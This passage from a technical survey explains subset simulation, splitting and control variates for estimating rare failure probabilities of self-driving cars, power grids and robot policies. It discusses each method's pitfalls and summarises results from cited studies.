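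Subset simulation carries out step 4 with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk whose long-run distribution is the required one. Starting from a surviving scenario, the algorithm makes a random change to each input and accepts or rejects it according to how likely the new value is under p. It then runs the simulator once on the altered scenario and returns to the previous one if the new score is above the level. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022), in *Branching Subset Simulation*, explain that the inputs are treated one by one because the standard algorithm struggles when there are many of them. The walks need no warm-up period because the survivors already follow the required distribution.

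### The ideal case

Suppose that μ is 10⁻⁶ and that the tester uses six levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1 and 1,000 independent runs. The relative error of an estimate is its standard deviation divided by the true value. For one level, the crude Monte Carlo formula gives a squared relative error of

(1 − 0.1) / (1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009

When independent estimates are multiplied, their squared relative errors approximately add. Over six levels they sum to 0.054, so the relative error of the whole estimate is √0.054, or about 23%. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 18 million runs to reach the same relative error as these 6,000.

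Splitting helps much more when the failure is rarer. With K levels of probability 0.1 and the same total number of runs, it divides the variance of crude Monte Carlo by about 1/(9K²μ). This factor is about 3,000 at μ = 10⁻⁶, but only 69 at 10⁻⁴ and 12 at 10⁻³.

Smaller steps work even better. *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables* (Walter, 2015) analyses the version that discards only the safest run each time. After M discards, the estimate is (1 − 1/N)^M, and its relative variance is μ^(−1/N) − 1, which is about log(1/μ)/N. With N = 1,000 and μ = 10⁻⁶, the method takes about 15,000 runs and gives a relative error of about 12%.

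Even when the method works well, its estimates are skewed. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, repeated a textbook example 500 times and found that the estimates were far from normally distributed, while their logarithms were close to normal. Confidence intervals should therefore be computed on the logarithmic scale.

### When the score leads away from the main failures

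The same work by Breitung contains a series of counterexamples with two inputs, u₁ and u₂. In the simplest, both inputs are independent and standard normal, and the score is the smaller of two margins:

- The first margin is 0.85 − 0.1u₁ up to u₁ = 3.5, and 4 − u₁ beyond that.
- The second margin is 2.3 − u₂ up to u₂ = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1u₂ beyond that.

The system fails if u₁ ≥ 4, which has probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, or if u₂ ≥ 5, which has probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The first region holds 99% of the failure probability. The first margin shrinks slowly until u₁ is close to 4, while the second shrinks mostly at the start. A scenario therefore reaches a score of 0.3 if u₂ ≥ 2, which about one in 44 scenarios satisfies, or if u₁ ≥ 3.7, which about one in 9,300 satisfies. Only about one in 200 of the scenarios that pass this level is heading for the main failure region. A sample of a few hundred often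 contains none of them, in which case all later copies move towards u₂ = 5.

Kinnear and DiazDelaO ran subset simulation on this example 100 times, and 77 of the runs missed the area around the most likely failure. A run that reaches only the second region estimates that region's probability, which is less than a hundredth of μ. The 23 successful runs tended to give estimates that were too high. The average of all 100 estimates, 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, was reasonably close to the true 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, but hardly any individual estimate was close to it.

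Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, repeated the experiment 10,000 times. With 500 scenarios per level, the average estimate was almost exactly right, but the relative error was 290%, whereas the ideal formula gives less than 30%. Each estimate took about 4,500 runs. In this example, splitting was slightly worse than crude Monte Carlo, which would have had a relative error of about 260% with the same number of runs.

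The score can mislead even when every margin in it is smooth and sensible. Breitung points out that many scores describe the same failure set and that the result can depend on which one the tester picks. Suppose a system fails if u₁ ≥ 5 or u₂ ≤ −4, and the score is the smaller of 5 − u₁ and 4 + u₂. Splitting on this score leads to the second region, which holds nearly all of μ. Multiplying the second margin by 100, as would happen if it were measured in centimetres and the first in metres, leaves the failure set unchanged, but u₁ then determines the ranking of almost every run. With 1,000 scenarios per level, most estimates would be near 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about a hundred times too low.

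The distribution of the inputs can have a similar effect. In another of Breitung's examples, one input follows a normal distribution up to 3.5 and has a much heavier tail beyond that. The copies move along the other input because moderate values of it lower the score faster, even though the heavy tail causes several hundred times as many failures. Sensor errors that look normally distributed in everyday data but have a heavy tail could mislead a tester in the same way.

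A constructed driving example shows the danger with an entirely natural score. Suppose that a car can crash in two ways:

- The gap to the car ahead closes slowly until the two touch, with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per scenario.
- The perception software fails to detect a stationary vehicle. This has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and is unrelated to how small the gap had been before.

The failure probability is about 6 × 10⁻⁶. The tester splits on the smallest gap to any other vehicle, with six levels and 1,000 runs at each. A missed detection doesn't become more likely as the gap shrinks, so each stage has about a 0.5% chance of containing one. In roughly 97% of repetitions, no missed detection appears at any stage. The tester then reports about 10⁻⁶, one sixth of the true value, with an apparent relative error of 23%.

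In about one of every 200 repetitions, one of the first 1,000 runs has a missed detection. That run ends in a crash, so it passes every later level, its copies dominate the sample, and the estimate comes out near 10⁻³. Averaged over all repetitions, these rare, large estimates make up the 5 × 10⁻⁶ missing from the others, just as the huge weights do in importance sampling with a missed mode. Splitting also gave estimates that were too low in Arief and colleagues' tests of Deep-PrAE.

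Breitung's main complaint is that users of subset simulation cannot tell from its output when this has happened. A textbook on the method suggests looking for kinks in the estimated distribution of the score, but Breitung replies that this helps only when the method fails because the copies move in the right direction but do not spread far enough.

For a process that unfolds over time, the perfect score is the committor, the probability of going on to fail from the present state, as Bréhier and Lelièvre (2018) describe in *On a New Class of Score Functions to Estimate Tail Probabilities*. In the constructed example, the committor would depend on what the software has detected as well as on the gap. Nobody knows the committor in practice, since a tester who knew it would already know the failure probability.

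Bréhier and Lelièvre also give a practical check. The splitting estimator they use is unbiased for any score, provided that every failing run reaches the top level, so a tester can repeat the estimate many times with each of two scores and see whether the confidence intervals overlap. In the constructed example, a second score based on the detector's confidence could expose the missing failures, but time to collision would probably give a similar estimate to the gap and miss them too.

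### Flat stretches and jumps in the score

The basic theory assumes the score varies continuously, so two runs never tie. Many natural scores for driving break this assumption. Time to collision is infinite whenever two cars are moving apart, and a count of traffic violations takes only whole values.

Walter shows that the standard estimator can then converge to the wrong value, however many runs the tester makes. One of his tests simulates a randomly moving particle to estimate the probability that it reaches a distant region before falling back into a nearby one. Each path's score is the furthest progress the particle makes. About 60% of paths make no progress, so they share the same score. The true probability is 0.068, but by Walter's formulas the uncorrected estimate tends to about 0.037 if the algorithm lets a replacement run tie with the one it discards, and to about 0.094 if it doesn't.

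Walter gives three unbiased corrected estimators. The first two use the number of tied runs, r. One requires replacements to score strictly better and multiplies the estimate by 1 − r/N. The other allows ties and multiplies the estimate by (N−1)/(N−1+r). The third breaks ties by attaching an independent uniform random number to each run, which restores the known error formula of the continuous case. In the particle test, all three averaged 0.068. The three estimators coincide when the score has no jumps, so the tester doesn't need to know beforehand whether it has any.

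These corrections fix the arithmetic, but a flat score still doesn't show which runs are closer to failure. If only one run in 10,000 gets past a plateau, that stage alone is as hard as a crude Monte Carlo estimate of 10⁻⁴. The version that requires strictly better scores can return zero when the chance of getting past is around 1/N or less. The version that allows ties keeps drawing runs until one gets past, so it needs more simulation as that chance falls. Bréhier and Lelièvre's algorithm can stop through what they call extinction, when all the runs have the same score and there is no better run to copy.

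### Copies that stay close to their originals

The ideal calculation assumed independent runs, but the copies start out identical and become different only gradually. Kinnear and DiazDelaO give the squared relative error of one level as

(1 − P)/(nP) × (1 + γ)

where P is the conditional probability, n is the number of runs, and γ measures the correlation between scenarios in the same random walk. If γ were 3 at every level after the first, the relative error in the six-level example would rise from 23% to 43%, and the tester would need three and a half times as many runs to bring it back down.

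Larger random changes could reduce the correlation and carry a copy from one failure mode to another. But most large changes to a dangerous scenario make it safe, so the algorithm rejects them and the copy stays where it was. Kinnear and DiazDelaO add that with a black box, the tester cannot know beforehand how large the changes should be.

In another of Breitung's examples, subset simulation usually missed at least one failure mode. The system fails if the product of two standard normal inputs is above 15 or below −15, so there are four equally likely failure modes, one in each quadrant. Breitung ran subset simulation 50 times with 500 scenarios per level. Nine runs found all four modes, 29 found three, 11 found two, and one found a single mode.

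Breitung warns that missing modes may cause a systematic underestimate. They should not here, because the four modes are mirror images. The chance of getting from one level to the next is the same in every quadrant, so the copies in three quadrants still give the right product. The estimate can be too low when the modes differ, as they do in the driving example. Even if the estimate is correct, missing modes would leave the engineers with an incomplete list of failures to fix.

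### Restarting a run from the middle

When a system receives new random disturbances at every timestep, the tester can re-randomise runs in another way. In the algorithm of Bréhier and Lelièvre, the tester discards the safest run, picks a surviving run at random, and copies it up to the moment when it first exceeds the discarded run's score. The simulator then continues the copy from that more dangerous state with new random disturbances.

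Splitting requires a simulator that can restart from a saved state, and the state has to include everything that influences what happens next. For a self-driving car, this includes the positions and speeds of the vehicles, as well as the software's stored data on the objects it is tracking, its uncertainty about them, and its current plan. If the tester restores the traffic but not this data, the car resumes mid-manoeuvre without it, and the conditional probabilities describe a different system from the one under test.

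If the simulator cannot save its state, the tester can replay the run from the beginning with the same random numbers and change them only after the branching point. This requires software that behaves identically on each replay, and each branch takes a full run. Subset simulation avoids branching mid-run by altering the inputs and running the whole scenario again. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) notes that the method needs only an input-output model. It is also the natural choice when all the randomness lies in the starting conditions, because a run restarted from the middle would then repeat itself.

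When failure depends on where the system is at a fixed end time, Bréhier and Lelièvre use scores that depend on time as well as on the state, and that reach the top level only if the run ends in failure. They also consider a more obvious score, the largest value that the quantity of interest reaches during the run. With that score, every copy may reach the failure threshold and then fall back before the end, in which case the estimate is zero.

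### Results on driving software

In their 2019 study of OpenPilot, Norden and colleagues used adaptive splitting with the smallest time to collision as the score. They re-randomised the scenarios with Markov chain Monte Carlo and simulated each one from the start. They made seven splitting estimates, each from 450 initial scenarios, and compared them with crude Monte Carlo using the same number of simulations. They calculated the reference value from about 160,000 crude Monte Carlo runs.

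Splitting did no better than plain Monte Carlo at a failure rate of 10⁻³ and reduced variance tenfold at 10⁻⁴, whereas ideal splitting with levels of 0.1 would reduce it by factors of 12 and 69. The results therefore fell short of the ideal by roughly a factor of ten, and correlation between the copies is a likely reason. The reference value was also uncertain, because 160,000 runs at a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ contain only about 16 failures, which gives a relative error of about 25%. That error is too large to detect a missed failure mode from the comparison if the mode accounted for, say, a fifth of μ. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples and the movement of the copies limit which failure modes the method discovers.

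Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, split in time and took their scores from traffic rules. They wrote each rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Each rule has a robustness value, which is positive if the run obeys the rule and negative if the run breaks it. For "always stay at least ten metres behind", the robustness is the smallest value of the gap minus ten metres over the whole run. If a rule has two parts joined by "and", its robustness is the smaller of their two values. This gives the tester a score for almost any rule, but it recreates the structure of Breitung's counterexamples, since one part may be in metres and the other in metres per second.

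The test scenario was a four-second motorway lane change around a stationary obstacle, with two other cars merging. All the randomness came from perception errors, which Innes and Ramamoorthy generated with a statistical model of a lidar detector fitted to 65,500 real observations. The tracking filter in the car's software carried its estimates from one step to the next, so a valid restart had to restore them too. The algorithm began with 250 runs and replaced the 25 safest in each round. A monitor stored the robustness at every timestep, so the algorithm could find the branching point without evaluating the rule again.

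| Traffic rule | 100,000 crude runs | Splitting, five repetitions | 250 crude runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ (± 6.2 × 10⁻³) | 1.2 × 10⁻² |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ (± 2.1 × 10⁻³) | 0 |
| Preserve the traffic flow | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ (± 3.4 × 10⁻³) | 0 |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ (± 1.8 × 10⁻³) | 0 |

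For the first three rules, splitting gave the right order of magnitude. A cross-entropy importance sampler with a neural network proposal did far worse, with estimates between zero and 7 × 10⁻⁶. For the fourth and rarest rule, the splitting estimate was seven times too high, and its spread was five times the estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy found that the result was sensitive to the number of runs discarded per round. For this rule, discarding very few or very many runs often caused extinction, where every run had the same robustness.

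The comparison with 250 crude runs favors splitting because splitting used many more simulations. By a rough count, it needs about 45 rounds to reach the probability of the first rule, which adds about 1,100 partial runs to the first 250. Crude Monte Carlo with 1,350 full runs would have a relative error of about 29% for that rule, while the spread of the splitting estimates was about 70%. Innes and Ramamoorthy say that the varying number of simulations complicates such comparisons. As in the OpenPilot study, splitting had no advantage over crude Monte Carlo for an event this common.

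### Proposed repairs

One group of repairs keeps the copies from all moving in the same direction. Kanjilal and Bect divide the input space into cones that start at its centre and give each cone its own sequence of levels, so a cone where the score falls slowly keeps its share of the runs. On Breitung's first example, with 500 scenarios per level, this reduced the typical error from a factor of about 80 to about 3, with nearly the same number of runs.

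The gain depended on where the boundary between the cones lay. Kanjilal and Bect tried three ways of dividing the space in two. Two worked about equally well, and in both, one cone contained at least half of the main failure region and almost none of the misleading one. The third used a left and a right half. The right half contained the main failure region and part of the misleading one, and the error was as large as before. They chose the cones by hand for a problem with two inputs. With hundreds of inputs there are far too many directions to cover, and a tester who knew which ones to separate would already know the failure modes. Kinnear and DiazDelaO's algorithm instead divides the space as it runs, based on where the samples lie, and starts a new splitting run in each part. This needs less prior knowledge, but a part of the space that contains no samples still gets no run of its own.

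Another approach is to learn the score from data. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to map each input to a vector, so that known failures and normal cases lie in different regions. The score measures how close a new case is to the known failures, for example by its distance from their centre. Subset simulation then uses this score in place of one written by an expert.

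Wang and colleagues tested the method on a classifier of handwritten digits, estimating how often random perturbations to an image changed the classifier's answer. They used a million random perturbations per image to get the true values. They chose the five best learned scores on 50 images and tried them on 100 others. The true probability averaged 4.03 × 10⁻³, and the learned scores gave averages between 4.02 and 4.03 × 10⁻³. Ordinary subset simulation gave an average of 9.6 × 10⁻³, and its mean absolute error was 400 to 500 times that of the learned scores, though it used about a third fewer runs.

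Part of this gap probably comes from the baseline's settings, since a well-configured splitting estimator should not average more than twice the true value. Wang and colleagues attribute the excess to a badly set threshold. More importantly, failures in this test were common enough for crude Monte Carlo to supply plenty of training examples. A tester facing a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ has few or none, and there is no reason to expect a score learned from one failure mode to lead to another. The method also counts a case as a failure when the learned score crosses a threshold, so the probability it estimates may differ from that of a real failure.

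Wang and colleagues prove a bound that holds at every level, even if the tester stops early. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at most 1/δ times the true probability of the path of levels taken. At 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. The proof assumes that the estimate for each level is not too high on average. A limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true probability would be more useful for a safety case, but the bound does not provide one.

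The usual remedy for scores that jump is smoothing, which replaces the discrete score with a related continuous one that gives the same failure probability. Walter compared a smoothed method with his own tie-counting estimator on a logic puzzle with 325 conditions, where a random assignment satisfies all of them with probability 6 × 10⁻²⁰. With a similar amount of computation, the smoothed method had a relative error of 33%, although theory predicted 12%, and the tie-counting estimator had about 18%. Smoothing had made it harder to re-randomise the copies properly. Counting the ties correctly may therefore be the better first step.

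None of these repairs removes the difficulty with high-dimensional scenarios that practitioners raised in *From Research to Practice*. The 21 practitioners, all at one car manufacturer, were commenting on a method that learns how cars follow each other from real traffic data and then applies subset simulation. In response to a different paper, they said many of their scenarios are recordings of real drives, which their tools cannot yet freely modify. Splitting, however, has to alter each surviving scenario slightly and run it again.

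## Control variates: why a correlated signal loses its value for rare failures

Importance sampling and splitting concentrate the runs on dangerous scenarios, and both can miss a failure mode as a result. With control variates, the tester samples from the nominal distribution, so each failure mode is as likely to appear in a run as it is in real use. But this also means that failures stay rare in the sample, and the correction from the control seldom reduces the variance enough to make up for that.

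### The estimator

In each of n runs, the tester records Z, which is 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise, and a control C, whose mean γ the tester already knows. The estimate is

μ̂ = Z̄ − β(C̄ − γ)

where the bars denote averages over the runs and β is a coefficient that the tester chooses. Suppose C tends to be high in dangerous scenarios. If the sample happens to contain too many such scenarios, C̄ exceeds γ and the formula lowers the estimate. The correction averages to zero, so the estimator is unbiased for any fixed β, however poor the control.

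The variance of one run's output is Var(Z) − 2β Cov(Z,C) + β² Var(C). It is smallest at β = Cov(Z,C)/Var(C), where it equals

(1 − ρ²) Var(Z)

and ρ is the correlation between Z and C. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance and cuts the number of runs by a factor of about five, while a correlation of 0.3 removes only 9%. In practice the tester estimates β from the same runs, which adds a small bias that fades as the sample grows.

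*Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2025) lists three requirements that limit the method in practice: a highly correlated control, a control mean that is known or quick to compute, and an accurate estimate of the covariance. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026) point out in their review *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* that a fast model with a systematic error still works as a control if its output rises and falls with that of the slower model.

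### Predicting a rare failure

A natural control for a failure probability is a predictor that looks at cheap features of a scenario and answers yes or no to whether the system will fail. Iyanda and Arief worked out how much variance such a predictor removes. Their result uses four quantities:

- the recall R, the share of failures for which the predictor raises an alarm;
- the false-alarm rate F, the share of safe scenarios for which it raises one;
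- the alarm rate A = μR + (1−μ)F, which is also the mean of the control;
- the precision μR/A, the share of alarms that are real failures.

A failure and an alarm occur together with probability μR, so the covariance of Z and C is μR − μA, which equals μ(1−μ)(R−F). Squaring this and dividing by the two variances, μ(1−μ) and A(1−A), gives

ρ² = μ(1−μ)(R−F)² / (A(1−A))

If failures are rare and the predictor raises few false alarms, 1−μ and 1−A are close to 1 and F is negligible next to R, so ρ² ≈ μR²/A, which is recall times precision. If F instead stays fixed as μ falls, the alarm rate A approaches F, and ρ² falls to zero in proportion to μ.

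If μ = 10⁻⁴ and the predictor's recall is 0.8, about 100 of a million scenarios are failures, and the predictor raises an alarm for 80 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so its precision is 0.8% and it removes 0.6% of the variance. With a false-alarm rate of 2 in 100,000, it raises about 20 false alarms, so its precision is 80% and it removes 64% of the variance.

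Overall accuracy is the wrong target here, because a predictor that never raises an alarm is right in 99.99% of scenarios but removes no variance. The first predictor is right in 99% of scenarios, and its false-alarm rate of 1% would be respectable in most uses of machine learning. Iyanda and Arief warn that the usual training criteria, accuracy and the area under the ROC curve (how well a score ranks failures above safe cases), don't measure what matters for estimation.

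When β is 1, the estimate is γ plus the average of Z − C, and Z − C is nonzero only on runs where the predictor is wrong. The tester must then estimate how often the predictor errs in each direction instead of how often the system fails. Unless the predictor is nearly perfect, those errors are about as rare as the failures, so measuring them takes a similar number of runs.

### Why a Gaussian proxy fails in the tail

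Before learned predictors, the control was often a single normally distributed variable correlated with the outcome. Earlier work on planning charging stations for electric vehicles used a normally distributed proxy for the electrical load as the control, with an alarm whenever the proxy exceeded a threshold. Iyanda and Arief prove that if the load and the proxy are jointly normal but not perfectly correlated, the variance reduction tends to zero as failures become rarer, for any threshold.

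This happens because an extreme load usually comes with a much less extreme proxy value. Suppose both variables are standard normal with a correlation of 0.61, and that failure means a load above 4.75, which has a probability of 10⁻⁶. When the load is 4.75, the proxy averages only 0.61 × 4.75, or about 2.9. An alarm that triggers when the proxy exceeds 2.9 catches a little over half the failures, but about 1,900 scenarios in a million trigger it, so only one alarm in a few thousand coincides with a failure. Raising the threshold to 4.75 makes alarms as rare as failures, but the alarm then catches fewer than 2% of failures. Recall times precision is below 0.1% in both cases.

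A better proxy only delays the loss of value as failures become rarer. Even at a correlation of 0.98, the share of variance removed falls from 54% at μ = 10⁻³ to 38% at μ = 10⁻⁶.

This matters beyond power grids because testers usually judge a fast model by how well it agrees with a slower one on ordinary cases. Strong agreement on those cases is little evidence that the models agree on the extreme cases that determine a failure probability.

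### Learned controls on a simulated power grid

Iyanda and Arief tested learned controls on a synthetic simulator of a feeder, the line that supplies a district and its charging station. Each simulated day has a temperature anomaly, an error-prone demand forecast and a 15% chance of a storm. A short formula combines these with random noise to give the peak load, and the feeder fails if that load exceeds its rating. They adjusted the rating to set μ to exact values from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶.

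The table shows the share of variance removed by each control: the Gaussian proxy, here the forecast alone, and several learned predictors. The simplest predictor raises an alarm when the temperature exceeds a learned threshold. The strongest predicts the peak load from all three features using boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees.

| Control | μ = 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
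| Gaussian proxy | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature threshold | 27% | 26% | 25% | 25% |
| Boosted trees, trained on extreme days | 64% | 63% | 62% | 60% |
| Boosted trees, trained on ordinary days | 34% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Best possible with these features | 65% | 64% | 64% | 63% |

Both sets of boosted trees were trained on 10,000 simulator runs. The unsuccessful set was trained on days from the nominal distribution, almost none of them extreme. Tree models predict a constant beyond the range of their training data, so these trees could not separate dangerous days from merely hot ones. The other set was trained on days from a distribution shifted towards hot days with high demand forecasts, which produced hundreds of failures even at μ = 10⁻⁶. Because the trees were trained to predict the load itself, the same training set worked for every rating.

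The last row is the upper limit for any learner. The features leave out some of the simulator's randomness, so they determine only a probability of failure on each day. The limit is the variance of that probability across days, divided by μ(1−μ). Halving the hidden noise raised the limit from 64% to 79%, and doubling the noise lowered it to 38%. In driving, a predictor given the positions of the other cars but not the sensor noise would have a similar limit. Adding the noise to its features would raise the limit but also make the outcome harder to learn.

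Even at the ceiling, most of the original problem remains. At μ = 10⁻⁶, the boosted trees reduce the 3.8 × 10⁸ runs of crude Monte Carlo to 1.5 × 10⁸, plus about 12,000 for training. The factor of 2.5 hardly changes with μ, so the number of runs still grows as 1/μ. To bring 3.8 × 10⁸ runs down to 10,000, the predictor would have to make no more than about one error for every 38,000 failures, and a tester with a predictor that accurate would hardly need the simulator.

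For this particular system, importance sampling looks much more efficient, and the shifted distribution used for the training runs can serve as its proposal. By a rough calculation from the simulator's formula, weighting the failures among those 10,000 runs by their likelihood ratios would already estimate μ = 10⁻⁶ with a relative standard error of about 10%. The control variate needs about 40 million runs for the same precision.

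That shortcut works because three features describe a day and it's obvious which changes in them make failure more likely. When the tester is unsure which changes do, the control variate is safer. Suppose the training distribution misses one of two equally likely failure modes. An importance sampling estimate based on it would usually be half the true value. A predictor trained on it would have at most half the recall and remove less variance, but the estimate would still be right on average because the runs from the nominal distribution would contain both kinds of failure in the right proportions.

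That protection requires enough failures in the sample. With only about two failures, Iyanda and Arief found that the estimate of β was so unstable that the control could increase the variance, and the confidence intervals were too narrow. With about twenty, nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 92% to 98% of the time. At μ = 10⁻⁶, observing twenty failures takes about 20 million runs.

These results come from a made-up formula for a power grid, chosen so that exact answers were available for comparison. They confirm the theory, but they don't show that anyone can learn an equally precise predictor for a self-driving car.

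### Too many controls in a driving scenario

Control variates have produced larger gains on driving, but they were added to importance sampling, not used in place of it. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) starts from an accelerated driving environment that makes the surrounding traffic more dangerous only at critical moments. It builds the proposal distribution for this environment from several surrogates, here simple models of how the vehicle under test might behave. Each surrogate j gives a proposal q_j, and the test samples from a mixture q of all the q_j.

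When scenarios are drawn from a mixture q of proposals q_j, the ratios q_j(x)/q(x) can serve as controls. Each ratio has a mean of exactly 1, because q cancels in the expectation and q_j is a probability distribution, so the tester needs no extra simulation to find it. A linear regression of the weighted test results on these ratios gives the coefficients, which fits the correction to the vehicle actually tested. Owen and Zhou proved that the best coefficients give a variance no greater than the best single proposal would achieve with its own share of the runs. The mixture can therefore include poor surrogates without losing much precision.

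The number of controls grows exponentially with the length of a scenario. The test draws from a mixture at every timestep, so the proposal for a whole scenario is a product of mixtures. Expanding this product gives a separate term, and a separate control, for each possible sequence of mixture components. Yang and colleagues calculate that ten proposals over ten seconds, at ten steps per second, give 10¹⁰² controls. The regression would have to invert a matrix with that many rows.

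Their remedy, sparse control variates, uses only the critical moments, because at every other moment the traffic follows the nominal distribution and needs no correction. A scenario with l critical moments and J proposals has J^l controls. Since l varies, Yang and colleagues group the scenarios by l and run a separate regression in each group. J^l can still be large, but the number of tests in a group limits how many independent coefficients the regression can fit, which keeps the computation manageable. The grouping adds some variance that even ideal proposals would not remove.

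They tried the method on an overtaking scenario lasting up to 20 seconds, in which a car in the left lane may cut in ahead of the automated vehicle. Each scenario had more than 1,400 variables. They counted the tests needed for a 90% confidence interval extending 30% either side of the estimate:

- 1.21 × 10⁸ in ordinary simulated traffic, which implies a crash probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷;
- 6.76 × 10⁶ in the accelerated environment, 17.9 times fewer;
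- 5.92 × 10⁵ with sparse control variates as well, a further 11.4 times fewer.

These counts come from one ordering of the test results. Over 200 random reorderings, the controls gave an average further gain of 6.8. When Yang and colleagues changed the vehicle's parameters, the gain ranged from 6.8 to 13.4 and averaged 10.1. It was smallest when the vehicle matched one of the surrogates exactly, because a mismatch made the accelerated test less efficient and left more variance for the controls to remove. An earlier conference paper, *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates in Overtaking Scenarios* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022), reported a gain of about 30 in a simpler version of the scenario.

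Every vehicle and surrogate in these tests used a standard car-following formula. Learned driving software could behave much less like its surrogates, which would weaken the correlation. The control variates also only adjust the results of tests that the accelerated environment has already generated, so they can't correct for a type of crash that none of the surrogates led it to produce.

### Averages and tails

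The control variate method has had its clearest success in robotics with averages. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, used simulation as a control for real-world tests. They collected n pairs, each with a real and a simulated result for the same scenario, and another k results from simulation alone. Since nobody knows the exact mean of the simulated result, the k extra runs serve to estimate it, and the variance becomes

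(1/n) · (1 − ρ² · k/(k+n)) · Var(F)

where F is the real-world result. The method works best when the correlation is strong and simulated runs greatly outnumber real ones.

For an automated vehicle at intersections, Luo and colleagues used 138 pairs of real and simulated drives and 781 further simulations. They estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle, for which real and simulated values had a correlation of 0.995. The control variate removed 82.9% of the variance, close to the 85% that a perfect correlation would allow with these numbers of runs. Without simulation, the same precision would have required 807 real drives. For the average distance from the centre of the lane and for drives on curved roads, the reductions ranged from 69.5% to 81.7%.

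Luo and colleagues also tested how well a four-legged robot followed commanded velocities. The correlation between simulation and reality was only 0.07, and the control variate removed about 0.3% of the variance. They then trained a model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded velocity, which raised the correlation to 0.62. But the training used 40 to 50 of the 200 pairs, and the net reduction in variance was only about 6%.

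They call tail risk critical but outside their focus, and make no claim about it. The formula shows why their results would not carry over. If F recorded whether a drive failed, and the probability of failure were 10⁻⁶, all 138 real drives would almost certainly end safely. The estimated covariance of F with any control would then be zero, and so would the estimate of μ. More simulations would not help, because the tester would have no real failures to compare with the simulated ones.

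Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) reached almost the same estimator from a different direction in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Their framework, SureSim, applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. In its basic form, the estimate is

(average simulated result) + (average of real minus simulated result over the pairs)

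The second term, called the rectifier, corrects the simulator's bias. The estimator is a control variate estimator with β fixed at 1 and the control's mean estimated from extra simulations. Iyanda and Arief note that prediction-powered inference with an adjustable coefficient is algebraically the same as their own estimator.

Badithela and colleagues evaluated a robot arm that picked up objects and put them down elsewhere, and scored each attempt between 0 and 1. They used 60 paired results and hundreds to thousands of additional simulations:

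| Policy under test | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy trained on one task | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π₀, a general robot model, with four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π₀ with three starting positions | −0.05 | none |

The last two rows differ only in whether the tests included one difficult starting position. The robot did worse from that position in both simulation and reality, and this shared difference accounted for most of the correlation. Among the three easier positions, the simulator could not predict which attempts would go badly. This problem is harder for rare failures, because the tester is no longer measuring the ordinary successes and failures that produce a good correlation.

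Badithela and colleagues also criticise the confidence intervals in Sim2Val, which Luo and colleagues compute by putting an estimated variance into Chebyshev's inequality. This guarantees coverage only if the estimate is at least as large as the true variance, and with few real trials it can be too small. When Badithela and colleagues used one simulator in place of reality, the coverage of these intervals could fall as they added simulations. SureSim instead uses intervals that are valid for any number of trials.

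Valid confidence intervals also show the limit for rare failures. Suppose 60 paired trials contain no failure in either simulation or reality. At 95% confidence, the robot could still fail in up to about 5% of the cases where the simulator predicts success, and running more simulations cannot lower that bound.

### Cheap models combined with importance sampling

When the target system is itself a simulator, the tester can run both it and the fast predictor under a proposal distribution instead of waiting for natural failures. The tester needs a proposal even before the first run of the target system, to estimate the predictor's mean. This mean is the predictor's alarm rate, which is about one in a million for a precise predictor of a one-in-a-million failure. Estimating it to within 10% by crude Monte Carlo would take hundreds of millions of predictor evaluations. Iyanda and Arief used importance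 sampling over the three features to compute it.

How cheap the control needs to be follows from their formula for the best division of a fixed budget. If one evaluation of the control costs a fraction c of an expensive run, the variance relative to crude Monte Carlo at the same total cost is

(√(1−ρ²) + √(cρ²))² / (1+c)

With ρ² = 0.6, the reduction is 60% if the control takes no compute, about 50% if it takes a hundredth as much as the full run, and only 30% if it takes a tenth. A coarser version of a driving simulator could easily take a tenth as much compute as the full one, so it might help little as a control even if the two agreed well.

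Sampling from a proposal also makes imperfect predictors more useful. The predictor with a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 1% removed 0.6% of the variance at μ = 10⁻⁴. If half of all scenarios under the proposal were failures, the same two error rates would give a ρ² of about 65%. In practice the false-alarm rate would rise, because the safe scenarios under a good proposal are mostly near misses. The varying weights would also affect the result. But the predictor's precision would no longer be low simply because failures are rare.

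In *Ensemble approximate control variate estimators*, Pham and Gorodetsky (2021) fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the failures of a fast model and used it as the proposal. They then ran the fast model and the full model on scenarios from that proposal and used the fast model's weighted output as a control variate. On problems that included a loaded beam and a plate, this reduced the variance by up to 50% compared with using the fast model only for the proposal.

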